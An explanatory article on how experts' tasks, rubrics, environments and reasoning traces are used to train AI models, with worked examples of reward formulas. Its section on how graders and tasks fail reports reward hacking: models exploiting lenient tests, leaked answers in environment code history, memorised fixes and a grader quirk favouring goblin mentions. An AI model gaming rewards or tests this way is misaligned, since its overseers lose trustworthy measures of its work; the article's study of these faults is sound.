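# Expert training data and reasoning traces for AI models, and who controls them

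## Where expert work enters the training of a model

Expert training data is material that lawyers, doctors, engineers and other specialists make for AI companies to train models on. It includes tasks, worked answers, grading criteria and corrections. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn from an enormous body of general text. The expert material comes later, is far smaller, and is meant to make the model useful at particular kinds of work.

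Experts write and grade the training material, mostly as contractors. Suppliers such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit the experts, organise their work and sell the data. Labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train leading general-purpose models and are the suppliers' main customers. Application companies, such as the coding firms Cognition and Anysphere, sell products for a particular use, built on their own or others' models. Enterprises are ordinary businesses, such as banks, hospitals and law firms, whose staff do the work that labs want models to learn.

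### From general text to graded tasks

Training begins with pre-training, in which the lab gathers vast amounts of text and the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists information from the open internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models as training data. People contribute to this stage only indirectly, because they wrote most of the web pages for human readers. The lab mostly collects and filters the text and removes duplicates.

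Predicting a web page is a different objective from doing what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that models fresh from pre-training often make up facts or ignore their instructions, and describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. InstructGPT is obsolete, but the paper records in unusual detail what the people involved did, and labs still use the same basic steps. Those steps are part of post-training, which covers all training after a model has learned to predict general text.

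In supervised fine-tuning, a person writes the answer that the model should have given, and the model learns to imitate it. OpenAI's contractors wrote the answers and 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts (the requests put to the model); the other prompts came from customers. The answers to the contractors' own prompts averaged only 38 tokens, about two lines of text. This stage produces a file of example answers, each paired with its prompt. Some also include a reasoning trace, a written record of the steps between question and answer. The examples show the model what one good answer looks like but give it no information about the faults in its own answers.

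Training on human preferences starts from the model's own answers. The model writes several replies to the same prompt, and a person puts them in order. OpenAI showed its contractors between four and nine replies at a time, so a single ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts the company then trained a second model, the reward model, which reads a prompt and a reply and returns one number, r. Training adjusts those numbers until they predict people's choices by this rule:

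P(person prefers reply 1 to reply 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If two replies have equal scores, the rule predicts that each has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A reply that leads by one point has a 73 percent chance, and one that leads by two points has an 88 percent chance.

After that, the reward model scores replies in place of the contractors, whose earlier rankings are the human contribution to this stage. The main model answers some 31,000 further prompts that nobody has labelled, and training moves it towards replies that score well. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the version produced by supervised fine-tuning.

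The contractors preferred replies from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to replies from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The model had learned these contractors' taste, but Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. On tasks where the answer should draw only on a supplied text, InstructGPT invented facts in 21 percent of its replies, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3.

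A ranking records which reply is better but not why. According to *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 article in The Verge, this leads models to pick up easy tricks, such as complimenting the user on an excellent point, instead of harder habits, such as checking facts against reliable sources.

Much of the recent demand for specialists comes from reinforcement learning with graded tasks. A person writes a task and a way to tell whether an attempt has succeeded. The model tries the task many times. A verifier, which may be a program, another model or a person, scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model towards the attempts that scored well. Nobody has to write out the ideal answer. Code suits this method because a program either runs or fails. A legal brief has no such test, so an expert writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a second model can use to grade the attempt. Other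 tasks need an environment, a simulated workplace or software system in which the model can act.

The resulting file contains a task and its grader. *揭秘Mercor*, a Chinese-language profile by the journalist Zhou Yixiao (周, 2026), reports that a task at Mercor usually consists of a prompt, any input files the job requires, and the grading criteria. Some tasks are much more elaborate. To make one fault-finding problem for a test of coding agents, engineers had to write 500 to 1,000 lines of logs from a healthy system, hide 10 to 20 lines of symptoms among them, and add chat records, monitoring tools and a reference repair.

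Detailed criteria also give a lab more information than a ranking does. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) points out that they show which requirements an answer missed as well as the fact that it failed. The method in *APTER* (2026) can use the same expert criteria to score attempts in reinforcement learning or to select example answers for supervised fine-tuning. A lab that buys a good set of criteria can therefore reuse it at different stages of training.

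### What counts as expert data

Expert data is material created to train AI models, and creating it requires professional or scholarly knowledge that an educated outsider lacks. In *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI’s Business Model?*, Palazzolo reproduces a request for such data that OpenAI put to scores of biology PhDs. OpenAI asked for a summary of the laboratory methods available before August 2024 for measuring the effects of many different variants on gene expression in parallel. Even keeping to the cut-off date required having followed the field.

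Crowd labels don't count as expert work because almost anyone can mark the stop sign in a photograph after a few minutes' instruction. Scraped web text doesn't count because it wasn't written to train models. A cardiology paper may hold more expertise than a hundred rubrics, but the cardiologist wrote it for colleagues and the lab copied it. Licensed archives, such as a newspaper's back issues or a bank's old reports, are excluded for the same reason, although the lab pays the owner for them under a contract. Many owners refuse to sell, which is part of why experts appeal to labs. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*, a 2025 TechCrunch article, covers this refusal.

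Whether data counts as expert data depends on the knowledge the task uses, not on the worker's degrees. If a student finishing a doctorate in mathematics earns money by marking a model's answers to school arithmetic, the result is still a crowd label, because the marking uses none of that advanced training. Longreads quotes the journalist Josh Dzieza on a chemist who at various times was paid to demonstrate poker and singing for AI. Those demonstrations were not chemistry data, because they did not use the chemist's knowledge of chemistry.

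Suppliers' headcounts are therefore a poor measure of how much expert data they produce. Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with degrees, a figure that beSpacific quotes from another of Dzieza's articles. That figure counts the people available but doesn't measure how much of their paid work draws on what they studied.

An expert's preference alone barely meets the definition of expert data. Suppose a doctor reads two answers to a patient's question and picks the friendlier one. Judging friendliness takes no medical knowledge, so this choice is also a crowd label, though a more expensive one. If the supplier had asked the same doctor which answer was safer for the patient, the choice would have been expert data. Both files would show a question, two answers and a mark beside one of them, so a buyer can tell them apart only by knowing the doctor's instructions. Many instructions simply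 ask for the better answer, in which case a single click reflects both tone and medical content, and nobody can separate the two afterwards. *Feeding the machine* notes that judging medical advice takes medical training, but it also reports that models trained on experts' preferences often just sound more expert while remaining unreliable.

The last case is a retired engineer with thirty years of old emails. The engineer used professional knowledge to write them, but wrote them to get machines repaired, and on their own they are only an archive. They become raw material when someone competent creates expert data from them, for example by turning an argument about a failed pump into a task, supplying the answer that proved right and writing down how to grade an attempt.

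### From image labels to specialists

For most of its history, labelling data for machines required little expertise. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, opened in 2005 and let companies pay thousands of people pennies apiece to label pictures of cats and dogs. CrowdFlower, which started in San Francisco in 2007 as Dolores Labs, used crowds to transcribe text and annotate images. In one early experiment, it collected 20 million assessments of people's faces within three months. The company later became Figure Eight, and the data company Appen bought it in 2019. Self-driving cars then created demand for another kind of image labelling, and workers on Scale AI's Remotasks platform drew boxes around traffic cones and stop signs.

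InstructGPT shows how the work changed when the product became text. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. To be selected, candidates had to flag sensitive passages and rank model replies much as the researchers did, write tactful answers to delicate prompts, and report which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. None of these criteria concerned medicine, law or programming. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, about half had an undergraduate degree as their highest qualification, a little over a third had a master's, and none had a doctorate. The instructions for the final evaluations identified medical and legal advice as high-stakes, but contractors needed no training in either field to judge answers. This was reasonable in 2022, because customers mostly wanted stories, lists of ideas and rewritten paragraphs, but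 it made less sense once chatbots could produce plausible code and diagnoses.

Mercor entered the business as a result of that change. Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha, friends from school who were then at university, started the company in 2023 as a recruitment agency. Their idea, which Roytburg (2025) traces in Fortune to a hackathon in São Paulo, was to place engineers from abroad with companies that needed programmers, handle the practical arrangements and keep a share of the fee. According to 周, the first customer paid $500 a week, and the engineer received about 70 percent of it. Software read the applications and conducted the interviews.

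According to *Feeding the machine*, Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers in early 2024, because OpenAI, Anthropic and others were trying to teach their chatbots to write code. The engineers soon complained of missing pay, and Mercor began dealing with labs directly. Quinn, in *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, traces the founders' insight to an August 2023 meeting with xAI, Elon Musk's lab. Felicis, which published Quinn's profile on its website, has invested in Mercor and so has some reason to credit the founders with foresight. At the time of the meeting, xAI was still pre-training its model and was not ready for human data, as one would expect, since expert work enters after pre-training.

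The recruitment software needed little change to recruit engineers for labs instead of start-ups. Start-ups had hired the engineers to build products, but labs wanted them to write programming problems, supply reference solutions, judge a model's code or insert bugs for it to find.

Other professions followed. Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* describes suppliers that contract with lawyers, medical doctors and PhD holders to grade models' answers. Poets grade verse for Mercor and economists help it design evaluations, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. Quinn also mentions radiologists, chefs and chess masters. The requirements can be narrow, as in a Mercor advertisement for people with an advanced law degree, native Mandarin and at least two years of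 legal practice in China to translate and organise Chinese legal material and check its terminology. Suppliers have also advertised for nuclear engineers and animal trainers, and one lab data company received a request for woodworking.

Crowd work continues alongside expert work. As of September 2026, Anthropic uses workers from data platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and carry out adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke a model into behaving badly. The company's description of its training data doesn't show how much comes from these workers and how much from specialists, so outsiders have to estimate the share of expert data in a current model mainly from what suppliers sell and researchers publish.

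## How tasks and rubrics turn expert judgement into a reward

In reinforcement learning, every attempt the model makes at a task needs a score. For code and mathematics, a program can run the model's code against tests or compare the model's final number with the known answer. This check takes little compute and gives the same result each time.

Legal memos are harder to score. Two good lawyers who review the same contract will write different memos, and both may be right. A memo can also be partly right, for instance if it identifies the main risk but omits a deadline. In a financial model, a program can check that the balance sheet balances, but not whether 12 percent annual growth is a sensible assumption for a regional dairy, and the client is paying the analyst mostly for that judgement.

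Experts can't grade every attempt by hand because there are too many. When Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested rubrics at Scale AI in *Rubrics as Rewards*, their model generated 16 answers to each of about 20,000 medical prompts, or some 320,000 answers in one pass through the data. With a rubric, the expert sets the criteria once, and a second model, the grader, applies them to every attempt. Each criterion therefore has to be a question that the grader can settle from the attempt itself, without a professional's training.

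Rubrics are useful even where a program can check the result, because a check on the final number gives full marks to a lucky guess. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes rubrics that deduct marks for spurious steps in a mathematical argument, and reports that combining program checks with rubrics has worked better than using either alone.

### From criteria to a reward

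*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) sets out the usual formula, which gives each criterion a weight. The weight is positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should not.

reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria met, penalties included) / (sum of the positive weights)

Dividing an answer's total points by the sum of the positive weights puts a task with five criteria on the same scale as one with thirty. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer whose penalties outweigh its points scores below zero.

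The following example is illustrative. A client asks for a review of a supply contract, and a lawyer writes this rubric:

- The memo explains that the cap on liability leaves the client to bear the cost of a data breach (5 points).
- It warns that the contract renews automatically unless the client gives notice (4 points).
- It states which country's law governs the contract (3 points).
- It gives the clause number for each problem (2 points).
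- It relies on a clause that the contract doesn't contain (minus 4 points).

The positive weights add up to 14. The model makes four attempts, and the grader marks each one against the list.

| Attempt | Criteria met | Points | Reward | Reward minus mean | Divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 2 | 11 | 0.79 | +0.21 | +0.65 |
| B | 5, 3, penalty | 4 | 0.29 | −0.29 | −0.86 |
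| C | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 14 | 1.00 | +0.43 | +1.29 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 0.21 | −0.36 | −1.08 |

The mean reward is 0.57 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread, is 0.33. The last column is the advantage, the number that training uses. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used method, computes it this way to compare each attempt with the others at the same task. Training makes the model more likely to write answers like C and, about half as strongly, like A. It makes answers like B and D less likely.

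The lawyer may disagree with the order at the bottom of the table, where attempt B invented a clause and still scored higher than D, which was only thin. To put B last, the lawyer would have to raise the penalty above 5 points. Choices like this put professional judgement into the reward, and they are easy to get wrong without working through a few attempts.

If all four attempts earn the same reward, as happens when a task is far too easy or far too hard, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* also notes that every token in an answer receives the same advantage, with no record of which criterion earned it. Training therefore discourages B's correct account of the liability cap along with the invented clause, and the model can learn to tell the two apart only from many attempts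 at many tasks.

### How professionals write criteria and tasks

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known set of rubrics written by professionals. It is a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models, but developers have also trained on its criteria. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a Chinese counterpart, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Models generated most of the conversations, so the physicians mainly contributed the criteria. These cover, for example, when to send someone to an emergency department, when to ask for more information and how to answer under uncertainty.

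Each HealthBench criterion carries between minus 10 and plus 10 points, according to *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026). A GPT-4 model judges each criterion separately as met or not met. A single conversation can score below zero, but HealthBench averages the scores across conversations and raises any negative average to zero.

When a rubric adds up points, an answer's strengths can make up for its weaknesses, which physicians don't always accept. *ClinConsensus* attaches 30 criteria to each of its 2,500 cases and gives no credit to an answer that scores below a threshold of 10, which physicians helped to set. *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, still adds up points but deducts 5 for failing a safety criterion.

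Professionals wrote whole tasks for GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing, engineering and finance. The writers had at least four years' experience in their occupation, with an average of 14, and had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each based a request on real work, supplied the files a colleague would have received (up to 38) and produced the finished document, spreadsheet or design. A task took a professional seven hours on average.

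For their main results, Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals in the same occupation to rank two or more unlabelled pieces of work, rather than score them with rubrics. Each comparison took more than an hour. In 2025 these graders rated work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the human professional's on 47.6 percent of the 220 tasks in a public subset. The tasks left out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or conversation with colleagues, so the results don't measure performance on whole jobs.

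Both benchmarks have quickly become outdated. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) cites a score of 32 percent for the leading models on HealthBench's hardest cases, but that figure is from the benchmark's release, several generations of models ago. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, dropped its version of GDPval from its main index. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60 percent of that index.

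Newer tests give a better idea of where models stand. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* pages list top scores of 75.5 percent on long tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting (Claude Sonnet 5.5) and 61.8 percent on accounting (Claude Opus 5.5). Anyone with access to experts can still get harder tasks written. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports a best score of 12 percent on a test that covers chip design, quantitative trading, law and eight other specialist fields.

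### What training on rubrics achieves

*Rubrics as Rewards* remains the clearest experiment on whether rubrics improve training. Gunjal and colleagues trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on medical and scientific questions. One question gave the weight and blood results of a patient with severe acidosis and asked how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. A textbook formula gives 780 units. The reference answer is about 150, because correcting the whole deficit at once is dangerous. The rubric gave 5 points for using the formula, 5 for recommending the lower dose and 4 for explaining why the two differ.

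The medical model scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench, in relative terms, than a copy trained with a grader that gave each answer a mark from 1 to 10. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain was up to 7 percent. Multiple-choice tests aren't scored with rubrics, so the model had learned more than how to get high marks from one kind of grader.

Models wrote those rubrics from reference answers. Gunjal and colleagues compared them with physicians' rubrics by training more copies of the model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing those copies on 1,000 others.

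| What the model learned from | Score on HealthBench (percent) |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4 |
| A mark from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| A mark from 1 to 10, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7 |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9 |

Giving the grader a reference answer raised the score by nearly 8 points, and turning that reference into criteria added about 4 more. A rubric that a model wrote without a reference did hardly better than a plain mark given with one. The physicians' rubrics did about as well as those a model derived from references. This suggests that the scarce thing an expert contributes is knowing the right answer, and that a model can do much of the work of breaking that answer into criteria.

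The simple formula of adding up weights worked less well overall than showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single mark. Removing the criteria's importance labels or the penalties did no harm. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the penalties were weak because a model wrote them, since predicting the worst mistakes takes human experience. The same small OpenAI model graded answers in both training and the final test, so part of the gain may reflect that model's biases.

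Research in 2026 has mostly tried to get more use out of each rubric or to write fewer by hand. *Health-SCORE* (2026) takes HealthBench's criteria for tasks with clinical data, groups similar ones with help from domain experts, and condenses them into 29 criteria that apply to many questions. This approach only partly contradicts Gunjal and colleagues' finding that a fixed list of generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each question, because their list contained items such as "response is concise", while the 29 came from physicians' detailed work. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats writing rubrics by hand as too expensive and has a model research the evidence on a question before it drafts criteria.

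A fixed rubric also becomes less useful during training, because a criterion that every attempt meets no longer separates good attempts from bad ones. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) therefore trains the model that writes the rubrics alongside the model that answers. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) groups criteria by the ability they test and directs training towards the weaker abilities. It reports science scores up to 7.43 points above the starting model and up to 7.60 above methods that ignore this grouping. These gains are on research models, and labs have not published comparable figures for their products.

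### What goes into an environment

A rubric can grade a memo, but training or testing a model on work such as repairing a failing service requires an environment where it can search logs, run commands and change code. *APEX-SWE* (Kottamasu, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) describes what experts made for a benchmark of 200 such tasks, which Mercor and the coding company Cognition built. In half of the tasks the model must connect several business systems, and in the other half it must find and repair a fault.

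Each fault-finding task starts with a real bug and its fix in a public software project. The builders kept only fixes that changed at least 100 lines of code across three or more files. Engineers with at least three years' experience then recreated the situation around the bug. They scripted the logs, hiding the symptoms among ordinary lines, and took the bug report and much of the developers' chat from the project's public records.

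All of this runs in containers, sealed packages of software that start in the same state on any machine. One holds the code, and others hold the log store, the dashboard for searching it, and the chat and ticket systems. The model can't see the file containing the tests or the file containing the reference fix, which proves that the task has a solution. The model has an hour, and it succeeds if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the tests that passed before still do.

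Kottamasu and colleagues had tested eleven models by March 2026. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 40.5 percent of the tasks on average. By autumn 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 67.6 percent on Mercor's leaderboard.

The engineers also wrote rubrics for code quality, and the rubric scores often differed from the test results. Kimi K2 Instruct, a Chinese open-weight model, earned 75.0 percent of the rubric marks on the integration tasks but passed only 18.3 percent of them. Its code was sensible and carefully guarded against errors but failed particular checks. Grok 4 passed 36.3 percent, about twice as many, though its code scored only 46.4 percent for robustness. A lab that trained on only one of these measures would reward either fragile code that passes the tests or code that looks right but doesn't work.

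Some environments use the rubric itself as the test. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) does this for web applications, which can be written in many acceptable ways. Its criteria describe what a user should find when the page loads and what should happen after a click, but don't specify how the model should write the code.

### How graders and tasks fail

NIST, the US standards institute, uses the term "reward hacking" to describe a model converging on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. The model doesn't have to intend this, because training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour that scores well by mistake.

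Vague criteria are the simplest cause of grading errors. A criterion such as "The memo addresses the key risks" leaves the grader to decide which risks are key, so a fluent memo about the wrong ones may pass. Even when criteria are precise, graders sometimes award marks for things that aren't in the answer. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, found that some graders still gave a high mark for a criterion after the researchers deleted the relevant information from the answer.

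In the contract example, two such errors would reverse the effect of training. Suppose the grader misses B's invented clause and credits B with clause numbers it doesn't give. B's reward rises from 0.29 to 0.71, which is above the group's new, higher mean of 0.68, so training now pushes the model towards the memo with the invented clause.

Gunjal and colleagues point out that reward models trained on human preferences tend to favour longer answers. Rubrics can also favour length if they don't penalise padding. Under the contract rubric, a memo that lists every conceivable risk will earn the points for the two that matter and lose none for the rest. Clinicians who wrote reference answers for *WHBench* used 94 words on average, while models typically write 200 to 500.

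Graders can also reward features that nobody intended them to reward. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes how OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a nerdy persona. The reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the models learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained later models on some of those answers, and the habit spread.

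Sometimes the task itself is flawed. One chemistry question in *Rubrics as Rewards* is about how "immulcifiers" affect solubility. The word seems to be a garbled form of "emulsifiers", but the model that wrote the rubric treated it as a real term and assigned 4 of the 24 available points to explaining what immulcifiers do. Training on that question therefore rewards a model for explaining something that doesn't exist. A chemist would probably have noticed the mistake.

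Experts miss faults too, as the history of SWE-bench Verified shows. This benchmark of 500 programming problems was for a time the standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI released it in 2024 after engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three reviewers for each. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found material faults in 59.4 percent of them. That share doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model kept failing, but at least 82 of the 500 problems, about one in six, were faulty.

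In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test required a function with a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct program that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that fixed three.

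A problem like this harms training as well as testing. If every attempt fails, the rewards are equal and the lab has wasted its computing time. If one attempt happens to use the hidden name, it gets a large advantage, and the model learns to guess what the tests contain. A model can also pass by remembering the missing detail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and in its written reasoning for one of them it recalled release notes that described the missing detail. Every leading model OpenAI examined could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts word for word.

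OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The engineers found some tests that were too strict and many that were so lenient that an incomplete repair could pass. A model trained with lenient tests learns to stop before the repair is complete.

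An environment can also contain the answer to its task. CMLKevin and Sun (2026), in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, report that two thirds of the environments the Chinese company Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model had leaks in the stored history of the code. A model that looks there can score well without doing the work. CMLKevin and Sun are seeking support for a group that would audit such environments, so they have an interest in showing the problem is large. They blame unreliable suppliers and a shortage of staff to check what labs buy, and say labs are reluctant to slow development for such checks.

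### Repairs

Review by other professionals is the usual first safeguard, but reading a task is a weaker check than attempting it. Every GDPval task went through at least three human reviews, and five on average, with revisions in between. SWE-bench Verified also had three reviewers per problem, but its faults became clear only when strong models kept failing the same problems.

Trial runs can expose faults in a task or its tests. APEX-SWE required the human engineer's solution for each integration task to pass every test, and separately checked that a shortcut couldn't satisfy the tests. If a model fails every one of many runs on a new task, the tests may be wrong, and if it succeeds on a task that should be impossible, the answer may have leaked.

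Models can now do much of the inspection. OpenAI used an automated filter to pick out 286 suspicious tasks from the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro. AI agents then ran the tests and studied the failed attempts, and a researcher made the final judgement. In parallel, five engineers reviewed each of the same tasks. The agents and the researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and the engineers counted 249. The engineers were especially good at spotting lenient tests, which they named as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, compared with 4.1 percent for the agents.

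The grader also needs checking. Gunjal and colleagues took about 3,000 answers that practitioners had approved, made a deliberately altered version of each, and counted how often the grader preferred the original. Graders of every size did better with a rubric than without one, and small ones improved most. Fan and Yoon change one relevant fact in the prompt and revise the criteria to match. They give credit only when the answer contains evidence for it.

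Prime Intellect, a company that trains open models, argues in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) that better rewards are only part of the remedy for reward hacking, because whether a model finds a loophole also depends on how training unfolds. A lab therefore has to keep reading samples of high-scoring attempts throughout training, even when the task passed every check beforehand.

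Disagreement among professionals limits all of these checks. On GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts in 66 percent of comparisons, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (71 percent). Some of the experts' disagreement comes from carelessness, which a second reviewer can catch. The rest comes from competent people wanting different things from a memo or a slide deck, and in those cases the lab has to choose whose preference the model will learn.

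## Reasoning traces written by people and by models

Graders use a rubric to judge the finished answer, but labs also train on the steps that lead to an answer. People use the term "reasoning data" for four different records of those steps: worked solutions written by experts, experts' marks on each step of a model's solution, reasoning generated by models, and trajectories, which are full records of the actions a person or model takes in software.

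One school algebra problem is short enough to show all four. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used it to show how people labelled solutions for OpenAI. The problem asks for the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and has a denominator 7 less than 3 times its numerator. The records below are illustrative.

| Kind of data | What the file contains | Who makes it |
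|---|---|---|
| Worked solution | Let the numerator be x, so the denominator is 3x − 7. Then 5x = 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 14, so x = 14. | An expert |
| Marks on steps | "The denominator is 3x − 7": right. "5x = 2(3x − 7)": right. "5x = 6x − 14": right. "So x = 7": wrong. | An expert, marking a model's solution |
| Generated reasoning | 5x = 6x − 14, so x = 7. Check: the denominator would be 14, and 7/14 is 1/2. That's wrong. Subtract 5x from both sides: 0 = x − 14, so x = 14. Check: 14/35 = 2/5. | A model |
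| Trajectory | Open Python and solve x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. Result: 14. Compute 14/35. Result: 0.4. Answer: 14. | A person or a model, using software |

The expert's solution contains no mistakes, because people usually tidy their work before handing it in. The generated reasoning contains a mistake, a check that exposes it and a correction, so a model that imitates it can learn to check its work. The Chinese lab DeepSeek argues in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that human answers often leave out reflection and verification. Research papers make human and model-written traces harder to tell apart by calling both "expert traces", even when the expert is a stronger model.

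### Imitating the steps

The simplest use of a trace is supervised fine-tuning. Training raises the probability the model gives to each token of the steps as well as of the answer:

loss = −log P(trace and answer | question), summed over all examples

When a lab trains a model on a trajectory, it leaves the tool results in the text the model reads but doesn't train the model to predict them, because the software produced them.

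Every token counts equally in this sum, so a long trace can outweigh a one-word answer. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) had a commercial model write 252,507 explanations for Chinese language tasks such as sorting texts by topic. Their smallest model averaged 73.4 percent when it learned only the correct labels, 61.3 percent when it learned to write an explanation before the label, and 68.1 percent when the explanation came after. Calculating separate losses for labels and explanations, so that the longer text didn't dominate training, raised the average to 77.0 percent. Explanations also helped models with kinds of task they hadn't trained on. They seem to hurt mainly when a task needs little reasoning but explanations make up most of the training tokens.

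*Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) describes how small reasoning models can stop writing out their reasoning after fine-tuning on files that contain only questions and answers. Many files of expert answers have that form, so a lab that buys one may have to add model-written traces or adjust the training before it can safely use the file on a reasoning model.

### Marking each step

Process supervision uses labels on individual steps to train a reward model that judges the path to an answer as well as the result. Lightman and colleagues had people label each step of a model's solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and the training data covered each solution only as far as its first mistake. The full dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 mathematics problems.

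After training, the reward model estimates the probability that each step in a solution is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. If it gives 0.98 to each sound step in the fraction problem and 0.10 to "So x = 7", the flawed four-step solution scores 0.09, while one with four sound steps would score 0.92.

OpenAI used these step-level scores to choose among many solutions to the same problem, not to train the model that wrote the solutions. The system solved 78.2 percent of 500 competition problems this way. Current models solve such problems easily, but the comparison between kinds of feedback is still useful. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, choosing by step-level scores gave the correct answer 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3 percent for taking the most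 common answer.

The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a second, smaller test with matched data. Step-level feedback again gave better results at every amount of data. Human labeling would have been too expensive, so the large reward model supplied the labels. The researchers also estimated that choosing convincing wrong solutions to label, instead of random ones, made each label 2.6 times as useful.

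Because of that expense, later research has moved towards automatic labels. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes the usual method, in which a model starts from a given step and finishes the problem many times. If most attempts from "5x = 6x − 14" reach the correct answer, 14, that step gets a high mark. If few attempts from "So x = 7" reach it, that step gets a low mark. This method needs an expert only to supply the correct answer, and *ScalePRM* (2025) tries to remove that need too by having models check the steps repeatedly.

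These labels are least reliable for the steps that take the most judgement to label. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models to answer questions by searching documents, and it used a model to label the steps. The research team checked 50 trajectories by hand and agreed with the model on 84 percent of steps. In a further audit by a leading model, agreement was 0.82 for final answers but only 0.12 for intermediate reasoning, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Few of the audited steps were intermediate reasoning, and labelling them meant deciding whether a passage of thought added anything useful, which people would probably disagree about too.

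### Keeping the attempts that succeed

A lab can also let the model write the traces and use the known answers to decide which to keep. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, set out the method as a loop:

1. Show the model about ten worked examples and have it reason through thousands of questions.
2. Keep the reasoning that ends in the correct answer.
3. For each question it got wrong, give it the answer as a hint and ask for the reasoning again. If the new reasoning reaches the answer, keep it and delete the hint.
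4. Fine-tune the original model on everything kept, then start again with the improved model.

The model was GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and is now obsolete and very small by current standards. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, it scored 36.6 percent when given only worked examples, 60.0 percent after training on the answers alone, and 72.5 percent after the loop. A model thirty times larger, trained on the answers alone, scored 73.0 percent. On school mathematics, the loop raised GPT-J's score from 3.1 percent to only 10.7 percent. People wrote about ten of the traces, and the model wrote the thousands of others.

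On a test with five options, a random guess passes the filter one time in five, and Zelikman and colleagues found that some of the traces it kept only restated the question as if it were an argument. The loop also needs a model that sometimes succeeds, and the older GPT-2 failed to get started even on arithmetic.

Zelikman and colleagues also asked 20 crowdworkers to rank explanations for the same questions. The crowdworkers were 74 percent more likely to prefer the model's explanations to the human ones, which had been crowdsourced rather than written by specialists. The researchers take this as a sign of how hard it is to get good explanations from people, and don't claim that the model reasoned as well as a person.

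### DeepSeek's recipe

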